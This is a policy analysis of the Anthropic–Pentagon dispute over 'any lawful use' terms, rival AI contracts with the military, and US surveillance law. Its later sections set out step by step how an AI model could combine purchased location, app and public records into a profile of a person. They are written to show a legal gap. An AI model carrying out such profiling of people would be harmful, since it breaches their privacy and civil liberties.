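In addition to setting a written policy, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a point the D.C. Circuit emphasized. This statement of principles includes respect for privacy and political freedom, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. A buyer who agrees to two written exceptions therefore also gets a model trained on those principles, and later on any revisions the company chooses to make. In California, the government's lawyers said that Anthropic might quietly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments."

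So far Anthropic has reduced its limits, agreeing in the negotiations to drop most of them. An ordinary contract term could have prevented either side from changing the limits without the other's consent. The California court found it undisputed that the Pentagon tests each new version of the models and controls when to deploy it.

The government's lawyers said their worry about altered models would remain whatever contractual rights the Pentagon had. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the February orders by accepting the "any lawful use" clause. A company that accepts the clause can still retrain its model, so the worry may be a reason to test models carefully or avoid a vendor one distrusts, but it is a poor reason to insist on the clause.

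### Support outside the government

Thayer's brief was the only outside one supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, and his institute is hardly independent of the administration. The court lists former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former defense secretary Leon Panetta among Anthropic's supporters. The number of briefs is a crude measure of professional opinion, since officers who agree with Hegseth had little need to write to the court. But no former commander argues for the designation in the public record of the case.

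Independent writers support a narrower claim, that the Pentagon may refuse to rely on Claude. A Just Security article criticizes the designation as punishment but says courts "would have strong reasons to defer" if the Pentagon had simply found Claude unfit for sensitive military settings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, begins its argument by acknowledging that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power to mitigate supply-chain risks."

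### Choosing another vendor and banning this one

Even Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet their needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lawfare makes the same point against the supply-risk designation: "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor."

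The arguments from democratic authority and from dependence easily justify that much. They also give the Pentagon a reason to keep Claude out of other companies' military projects, where it would have remained if the Pentagon had ended only its own contract with Anthropic. Blanche's statement fits this middle position. He wrote that if Anthropic's technology is part of the military's "sensitive systems", commanders must have full access to the company's models. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April, when it declined to supervise "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as MeriTalk reported.

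These arguments don't justify restricting a boot maker's accounts department, which Hegseth's February 27 order also covered. When a company uses Claude to pay its staff, no commander is at risk from a supplier's second thoughts. Hegseth's stated reasons for the order were that Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and that Big Tech must not hold the armed forces hostage. The first is a judgment of the company. The second might justify a wide ban as a deterrent, since a supplier that stands to lose most of its corporate customers will think hard before refusing a contract term. But such a deterrent works by punishing companies for refusing to sell on the buyer's terms, and Thayer says they are entitled to refuse.

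The government's lawyers did not defend the full ban, on deterrence or any other grounds. They conceded that it had no basis in statute and asked the California court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. *ICYMI*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that they also read the section 3252 designation so narrowly that it would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. That reading is consistent with a Pentagon worry about relying on Claude in the middle of an operation, but it is much harder to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would plant something harmful in military software.

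Outside defenders have mostly argued for the designation rather than the wider ban. O'Neill says that once a company is "materially intertwined with national-security operations", the government may treat its conditions as a supply chain concern. This claim applies to the military's suppliers, not to their other customers. According to Eastman (2026), writing after the September ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, which is an argument for buying from another supplier.

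However, the government never formally withdrew the ban. At the March hearing, its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the ban and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed." Lin thought the threat was real in practice even without a statute behind it, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly stop giving work to those that kept dealing with Anthropic.

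## Anthropic's case for refusing two uses

Anthropic agrees with the Pentagon that military decisions belong to the military, and Dario Amodei defends the two restrictions as exceptions to an arrangement he otherwise wants to keep. He opposes letting current models choose and kill targets without a person because he thinks they are too unreliable. He opposes using models for surveillance of Americans because he thinks a model can turn scattered data, which the government may hold lawfully, into a profile of any American. Improvements in models weaken the reliability argument but strengthen the surveillance one.

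### What Anthropic allowed

Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It also supplied Claude for simulations and operational planning, as Amodei wrote on February 26 in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to PPC Land, Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted about 98 to 99 percent of uses and objected to only two. That figure comes from one party to the dispute and doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each use.

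The two restrictions were purely contractual, and the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. The company has also worded the weapons restriction in more than one way. Its usage policy rules out "lethal autonomous warfare," while Amodei's February statement refers to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. In Emil Michael's missile defense example, a system that shoots down a missile in space on its own is fully autonomous by Amodei's definition, but it may not kill anyone, so the usage policy's wording might not cover it. A more precise clause could have settled that example without either side giving up its principle.

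### Models that are not dependable enough

Amodei calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and says that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical too. But in February he objected that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models' reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

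The concern arises because, as Judge Lin explains, language models can give answers that depart from their developers' goals or repeat errors in their training data, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. An analyst can check Claude's summary against the original document, but if a weapon fires on Claude's judgment alone, nobody can check that judgment until afterwards.

In an email to Michael on January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. This division of labor is reasonable, because Anthropic has watched its models fail in ways a customer may not have seen, and the military knows the consequences of a failure in battle. But the Pentagon also tests each model before using it, so Anthropic is not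 the only one able to judge the models.

Amodei gave no error rate or test result in the February statement, and Lin quotes none from his emails. Outsiders can't tell how far short the models fall, or how good one would have to be before Anthropic dropped the restriction. Still, this is the least political of the company's arguments, because a manufacturer can decline to certify a truck engine for aircraft without being accused of trying to control the military.

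### Too few people in control

A second reason for the weapons restriction would apply however much the models improved. Repressive governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this check. He fears too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, a danger that more reliable drones would increase.

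In the essay he treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "bright red lines", but considers autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies have legitimate uses for them. He doesn't call for a ban on these weapons, but he wants guardrails first, perhaps with oversight by branches of government other than the executive. Congress could create that kind of oversight, but the Pentagon and a supplier could not do so by contract.

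### Profiles built from lawful data

In his argument about surveillance, Amodei wrote in February that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself. One might show that a phone was in a church hall on Tuesday evening, and another that its owner had read about a protest. An analyst could connect the two for one person in an afternoon. Doing the same for a whole city would take thousands of analysts, but an AI model could do it automatically for everyone.

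The essay gives a more extreme example. Amodei thinks the Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

In both examples, the cost of the work has protected people where the law has not. If Amodei is right about the law, which the government disputes, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not address his concern. He made the same point in an email to Michael, writing that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans."

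Anthropic also worried about Claude's reliability in surveillance. It told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For instance, an officer who asked for a report on a foreign agent might also get files on the agent's American neighbors.

Other companies' models can connect the same records, so Anthropic's refusal protects Americans only if other suppliers refuse too, or if the Pentagon does the work less well without Claude. Amodei seems to have had the other suppliers in mind. In June he said he had wanted to set a precedent about which government uses of AI are acceptable, according to a transcript of the Bloomberg Originals film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*.

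### An unelected company setting the rule

On March 5, Amodei answered the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making." He told Bloomberg that he might privately think a particular operation was a bad idea, but that Anthropic would not withhold its technology for that reason.

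This distinction fits the usage policy as written, but fits less well with Michael's sworn account that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception. A company that grants exceptions during an operation is making operational decisions, even if it means to help.

Some critics sympathetic to Anthropic also dislike how much depends on it. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Abiri (2026) credits the company with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has. But he says that whether AI should identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO." He wants the question settled by legislatures, treaties and the public. That objection applies to Hegseth's memorandum as much as to Anthropic's usage policy.

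Amodei accepts much of this. In the essay, he lists AI companies among those that might misuse AI to gain power, and calls for new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. In a February 28 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set the limits.

People still disagree about what a supplier should do until Congress acts. If Anthropic supplies Claude for every lawful use, the executive branch sets the rules. Refusing two uses takes little power away from elected officials as long as the Pentagon can buy another model. A company with a monopoly would have a much weaker case for refusing.

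The physicist Max Tegmark, a longtime campaigner for AI regulation, worries that voluntary limits won't last. "These companies all have their own voluntary red lines and they keep breaking them," he told The National (2026) in March, noting that Anthropic had recently revised some of its guidelines. The government's lawyers had the opposite worry, that Anthropic might add limits later. Amodei has admitted, in a footnote to the essay, that Anthropic has often drawn lines in its voluntary safety rules that later looked silly.

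### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, the day after President Trump's ban, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to more than 170, including an estimated 120 children. The military was still using Claude in the war, and people soon asked whether Claude had helped select the school as a target.

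American responsibility is fairly well established. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. According to those findings, the military was attacking an adjacent Iranian base that once included the school building, and officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

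Much less is known about Claude's part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Claude works inside Maven, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarizes documents there.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people for the mistake. The compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that analysts built over decades. Reviewers missed public information about the school, as well as new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. But in March the military was still investigating whether AI models had contributed, according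 to Times reporting relayed by Futurism. None of these accounts shows whether Claude ever processed a document about the compound.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about the Iran school strike in an interview released on June 10. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. But he said the use she described did not violate the two restrictions, because a human had made the final decision. Chang pointed out that anyone could have found the school's website with a Google search, and asked whether Claude should have spotted it. Amodei repeated that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, and said the case illustrated why a person must decide. In *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (2026), Manson and Chang wrote that his answer reflected a wider gap in AI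 executives' knowledge of how militaries use their products.

Amodei could not have known from Anthropic's own data that a person made the final decision. He was relying on how the military generally uses Claude, though the reports that people made the target lists support him. The strike is weak evidence that human control works, since human reviewers looked at the target and missed the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it could have compared the images or searched the web. That is a good reason to have a model check the reviewers' work, but not to let it fire without them.

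### Harm that the restrictions allow

If the Minab strike was within the rules, critics can reasonably question the value of those rules. Coda Story reports their argument that Anthropic's limits leave enormous room for abuse and that having a human in the loop does not necessarily prevent mistakes. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* contrasts Anthropic's stand on autonomous weapons with the military's use of Claude to select targets in Iran.

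Anthropic's weapons restriction requires a human decision but sets no minimum time for it, so an officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it still satisfies the restriction. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using a platform that runs Claude. Chang quoted an American official as saying that language models had raised the number of targets the military could hit in a day from 1,000 to 5,000. At that rate the military would have to approve a target about every 17 seconds, day and night. Many officers would share the work, but Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told Albergotti that there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review."

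The restrictions are narrow. Amodei's essay discusses four tools that could help a government seize or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning by AI. The restrictions cover only the first two. The surveillance restriction also protects only Americans, so the military could use Claude to build the same kind of profile of a foreigner.

Amodei replies that democracies need AI to defeat autocracies. He would let them use it for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. That exception explains why he singles out Americans, since he mainly fears a government turning its tools on its own people. It doesn't explain why reliability should matter only when Claude acts alone. A bad summary can also mislead the person who makes the decision.

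When Chang asked about the 5,000 targets, Amodei said that he wanted the country to be more powerful and that policy should stay with military decision makers. He has little room to say anything else, because if Anthropic had tried to limit the number of targets or the time spent on each, the Pentagon could have said with much more justification that a supplier was trying to run its operations.

Anthropic limits some harm by choosing its customers. In the same interview, Amodei said that the company does not work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, either directly or through Palantir, and that he did not believe it worked in Gaza. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that skeptics of the January essay pointed to the company's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal in February is some evidence that the contract did not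 decide its position.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft has applied a broader rule against surveillance that protects civilians in any country. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft reviewed the claims and found evidence supporting parts of the report. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

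The Microsoft case suggests that a supplier can extend a ban on mass surveillance to protect foreigners without giving up all its military business. It also shows how hard such a ban is to police. Microsoft ran the servers and could switch services off, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov, but Microsoft acted only after journalists had described the surveillance.

The Pentagon could draw a different lesson, since Microsoft withdrew a service that a military was already using. The practical damage may have been small, because the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the August story. Anthropic's refusal was milder: it declined new terms but left the existing service running.

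### The constitution and military versions of Claude

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic wrote the document for its "mainline, general-access Claude models." The company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution."

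Abiri calls this an extraordinary admission, because the principle about soldiers does not govern the versions of Claude that soldiers use. He concludes that only the contract restrained the Pentagon. His reading goes slightly further than Anthropic's statement, which does not rule out that military versions share some of the training. Lin found that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections, but Anthropic has not published a separate constitution for it.

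The criticism is fair to the extent that the public takes the constitution as a description of every Claude model. But a version trained to refuse may fail at legitimate government work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial model in 2025. With a contract, the buyer at least knows in advance what the supplier objects to. If Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse anything it identified as an abuse of power, the model might have protected civilians better, but a commander could not have known beforehand when it would refuse.

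## The terms other AI companies accepted

OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon contract covering "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. It argued that it could still protect much the same principles, chiefly by running its own filters on the model and keeping its staff involved. Google, xAI and several other companies have reportedly accepted similar clauses, though much less is public about their contracts.

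### What OpenAI agreed to on February 27

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement on the day of President Trump's ban. OpenAI published the agreement's main passages the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). *Our agreement* lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's two restrictions.

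The quoted contract text first permits the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, subject to "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The passages that follow narrow this permission, mostly by citing existing rules.

The Pentagon agreed not to let the models "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." OpenAI's own red line has no such condition. If no rule requires a person to control a particular weapon, this clause does not stop a model from directing it. Similarly, the contract bars the models from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where existing rules reserve those decisions for a person. It also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires the military to test such systems rigorously before deploying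 them.

For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with several existing authorities:

- the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States
- the National Security Act of 1947 and Executive Order 12333, which set general rules for the intelligence agencies
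- Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose

The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents. It allows domestic police work only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the military as a police force, and other laws permit it.

All of these rules bound the Pentagon before OpenAI signed. OpenAI gained a remedy, since it says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms. Termination might be slow, because standard federal contract terms require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending. The published passages do not show whether OpenAI's contract includes those standard terms.

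### Filters, cloud servers and cleared staff

OpenAI relies more on technology than on the wording of its terms. Its models run only on cloud servers, behind a "safety stack" that the company controls and can update. The stack includes classifiers, programs that can flag forbidden uses. OpenAI will not supply a version without safety training, or install a model on an "edge device", such as the computer aboard a drone. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models. Cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI does not say whether they can stop a use they object to.

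Anthropic had much less technical control than OpenAI has because it could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. OpenAI therefore has some basis for claiming that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's argument about the cloud is less convincing. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. A drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link would need one, but a weapon with a dependable connection could take instructions from a data center.

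The safety stack is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Emil Michael feared depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation, yet OpenAI's filters could block a request as soon as an officer typed it. If a filter stopped something lawful, the Pentagon could cite its right to use the technology for every lawful purpose, and OpenAI could cite the "full discretion" it claims over its safeguards. The published text does not settle which claim would prevail. The presidential memorandum of June, which limits vendors' freedom to alter models the military depends on, may strengthen the Pentagon's position.

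### The amendment of March 2

The first version of the agreement drew a lot of suspicion. Hegseth had refused to concede these points to Anthropic, so observers guessed that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker or, at worst, "completely toothless", according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. On March 2, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced additions to the contract.

Under the new text, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) remained critical, writing that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions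 about the company's willingness to do the government's bidding.

Still, the sentence on purchased data was a gain, because it names a practice rather than citing a law. If Dario Amodei is right that the government can lawfully buy such data, the sentence limits lawful use. The Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI on the same day that Michael completed his memorandum on the risk posed by Anthropic.

The Pentagon can argue that it conceded nothing, because the sentence begins with "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to introduce a clarification, and OpenAI reports that officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. OpenAI also says it asked the government to offer every AI lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

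### A search of purchased location data

The difference between the contracts is easiest to see in a hypothetical example. A Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies has bought phone location records for an American city, and an analyst asks a model to list every phone that was at a protest and trace each one to a home address.

Anthropic's restriction forbids this kind of search as mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is lawful. Under OpenAI's original text, whether the search was allowed depended on the law. A Pentagon lawyer could have argued that records anyone can buy are not "private information", or that a search with a written purpose is not "unconstrained". Both arguments have been much harder to make since March 2.

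The amended OpenAI text is stricter than Anthropic's in one way, because it covers the deliberate tracking of even one American. But it depends on intent, so it may not protect Americans whose records the Pentagon searches while looking for someone else. The table shows how the published wording applies to three versions of the request. No court has interpreted either contract on these points.

| May the Pentagon use the model to ... | Anthropic's two restrictions | OpenAI, February 27 | OpenAI, since March 2 |
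|---|---|---|---|
| identify everyone at a protest? | No | If lawful | No |
| follow one American for a month? | Probably, since this is not mass surveillance | If lawful | No |
| search a city's records for a foreign agent's phone? | Unclear | If lawful | Probably, if lawful, since it is not deliberately tracking Americans |

An analyst could have ignored Anthropic's restriction and run the protest search on Claude Gov without the company learning of it. OpenAI says that its system lets it verify independently that no one crosses its red lines, so its filters might catch the same search. Whether they would depends on how well a classifier can recognize a protest from, say, an unexplained list of coordinates and times.

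### If the law changes

The best objection to OpenAI's approach is that a clause restating current law weakens if the law does. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, and a president can amend Executive Order 12333. If a new directive allowed some class of weapon to attack without human control, the condition in OpenAI's weapons clause would no longer apply to that class, and the Pentagon would not have to renegotiate the contract.

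OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The company says the Pentagon must follow the current rules when using its models, even if the government later loosens them. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have a lasting limit on otherwise lawful uses of its models, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted.

The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09, January 25, 2023, only in the sentence about testing. The condition about human control has no date, and the surveillance authorities have none except the years in which Congress passed the two acts. Lawyers usually read a phrase like "applicable law" as the law in force when someone acts. OpenAI's public explanation might help show what the two sides intended, but it is only one side's account.

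Even if the text of a law were frozen, the government could still change its interpretation. Government lawyers initially decide what a surveillance statute allows, often in secret. For years, the NSA collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls under an interpretation of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that was secret until 2013. A supplier whose contract cited the act would not have known about that interpretation.

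OpenAI has some protection that doesn't depend on the law. The March 2 sentence on purchased data describes the forbidden conduct directly, although the clause it explains opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". The filters would also keep working after a change in the law, provided that OpenAI was willing to block uses that had become legal. Anthropic's restrictions never referred to the law, so on paper they would still have applied after such a change.

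### Google, xAI and later entrants

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to make its Gemini models available on classified networks. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that the models may be used for "any lawful government purpose". Google had not confirmed the deal when the article appeared, and the terms are known only through people familiar with them.

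By these accounts, Google kept less control than OpenAI. It can recommend restrictions but has no say in how the Pentagon uses Gemini, according to Android Authority (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. It is not public which settings the Pentagon can change or whether Google may ever refuse.

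Google still chooses some of its own projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. The withdrawal keeps Google's engineers from building such a weapon, but another contractor might use Gemini to help build one, since the new terms cover any lawful purpose.

Even less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok is among the models that replaced Claude in classified systems. Fortune (2026) lists xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that agreed to terms similar to Google's. The reports do not state whether any of the four companies negotiated exceptions, or who controls the safety settings.

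Most of the companies that signed did so after seeing what happened to Anthropic, or while it was happening. Fortune notes that Google can now argue that refusing the clause would carry significant legal and business risks. A company may accept the clause because of those risks even if it shares Anthropic's objections, so the number of companies that signed is weak evidence that the Pentagon's demand is reasonable.

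### The government-wide clause

The Pentagon got these terms from one company at a time. In March the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed putting similar terms into the AI contracts that agencies make through it. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require a contractor to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The license would end with the contract, and the contractor could not withdraw it earlier.

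The draft also barred AI systems from refusing a request because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", and it overrode any usage policy that conflicted with it. This went further than OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, since an agency could have called OpenAI's filters a discretionary policy. But suppliers did not have to retrain a model, so refusals it had learned in training could have remained. An agency and a supplier could also agree to change the license for a particular order.

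The irrevocable license was one of the provisions that drew industry's attention, according to the law firm Venable (2026). After strong objections, GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17. It limited the license to the purposes and work defined in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under those terms, an agency that had bought a model to summarize public comments could not have claimed a right to use it for surveillance.

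GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that it can apply before making a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. It took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The clause mainly protects government data, but it also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails.

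The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Suppliers must also make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considers the clause a significant improvement on the drafts. But in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), he says an official might still use this wording to try "to force the hand of a vendor."

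The clause applies to purchases made through GSA. The "any lawful use" requirement for the Pentagon's own AI contracts still comes from Hegseth's January memorandum.

### Employees who sided with Anthropic

OpenAI said the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California court. They signed it in a personal capacity.

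They argued that if the Pentagon was unhappy with Anthropic's terms, it could have canceled the contract and bought from a competitor. They also defended the two restrictions as a response to real dangers. They wrote that until there are laws on these uses of AI, the contractual and technical limits that developers set are a critical safeguard against misuse.

That second argument is awkward for their employers, because OpenAI had already given up part of the contractual safeguard and kept the technical one. In April more than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work of this kind. A similar protest had helped end Google's part in Project Maven in 2018. This time The Information reported the new Pentagon deal within hours of the letter, and Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

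## Whether existing law already prevents the uses in dispute

If the law already banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's two restrictions would add nothing to a promise of lawful use. The law bans some mass surveillance, but it mainly controls how officials obtain private information, so it places fewer limits on information they can buy. No statute bans a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and a Pentagon directive sets out how officials can approve one.

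### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated an official intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy as a search. Officials usually need a judge's warrant to enter a home or listen to a phone call. If the Pentagon recorded every American's calls and had a model transcribe them, it would almost certainly break the law, so Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, was right to call that kind of mass surveillance illegal.

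The protection is weaker once a person has given information to a company. In the 1970s the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records or in the phone company's list of the numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court made an exception, ruling five to four that police needed a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company, because the records trace nearly all of a person's movements. The majority called its ruling narrow and said it was not considering collection techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security."

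Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and antiwar activists. To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally has to show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Those foreigners sometimes write to Americans, so the government gets some Americans' messages too.

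The act covers wiretaps, physical searches and orders that make companies hand over records. An agency that buys a file from a willing seller does none of these things.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs U.S. intelligence work, including most collection abroad. Agencies may gather information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and inside the country they must use the least intrusive technique feasible. The order lets them collect publicly available information. A 2016 Pentagon manual for its intelligence units defines such information to include whatever the public can get "by subscription or purchase." A data broker's file that any advertiser can buy fits the definition, though one sold only to governments might not.

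### Why agencies can buy what they cannot demand

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government. It doesn't stop them from selling many of those records to a private company, and it doesn't cover most apps that collect location data. A data broker can therefore buy the records and resell them to a government agency.

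The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it bought commercially available phone location data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for it. The agency kept the American records in a separate database, and its staff needed special permission to search them, which it had granted five times in two and a half years. This was far from mass surveillance, but the agency had set the limit itself and, under its reading of the law, could have searched far more often.

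The agency's reading may be wrong. The phone company in *Carpenter* was under a court order, and it isn't obvious that a person's expectation of privacy should disappear because the government bought the data instead. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police program in which a contractor's planes photographed the city all day. The court held that the police conducted a search when they used the stored pictures to reconstruct people's movements, even though anyone could have seen each person from the air. A court could apply the same reasoning to purchased location data. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

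### A profile of one person

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit is interested in a phone that spent an hour near a military laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. The unit has a data broker's location file, which identifies phones only by an advertising ID. It asks an AI model to find out who owns the phone and what that person is like.

| Record | What the model learns | Why the unit may think it needs no warrant |
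|---|---|---|
| Purchased location data | The phone spends most nights at one house and most weekdays at a hospital | The broker sold it willingly |
| County property register | The name of the woman who owns the house | Anyone may read it |
| Purchased advertising data for the same phone | She uses a prayer app and a pregnancy app | The broker sold it willingly |
| Voter file and court records | Her age, her party registration and a recent divorce | State law makes them available |

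The woman has told some of these facts to an app and others to a county clerk, but she has probably never told anyone all of them. Without intercepting anything, the unit has obtained her name, her likely employer, her religion, her politics and a guess about her health.

Under the executive order and the manual, it still needs an authorized intelligence purpose, such as protecting the laboratory from spies, and it must limit how long it keeps the information and who sees it. A file listing her prayers and politics might also violate the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions for authorized law enforcement and for records that a statute or the person concerned expressly authorizes.

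These rules protect her best if the unit has no good reason to look at her, and are weaker when officials have a plausible purpose that covers many people. A worry about spies at the laboratory could justify looking at every phone that passed it in a year, and the model can repeat the same four steps for each one. Competent lawyers disagree about whether that would be lawful, so "any lawful use" does not clearly exclude it. Anthropic's restriction would have excluded it, at least once it covered enough people to count as mass surveillance.

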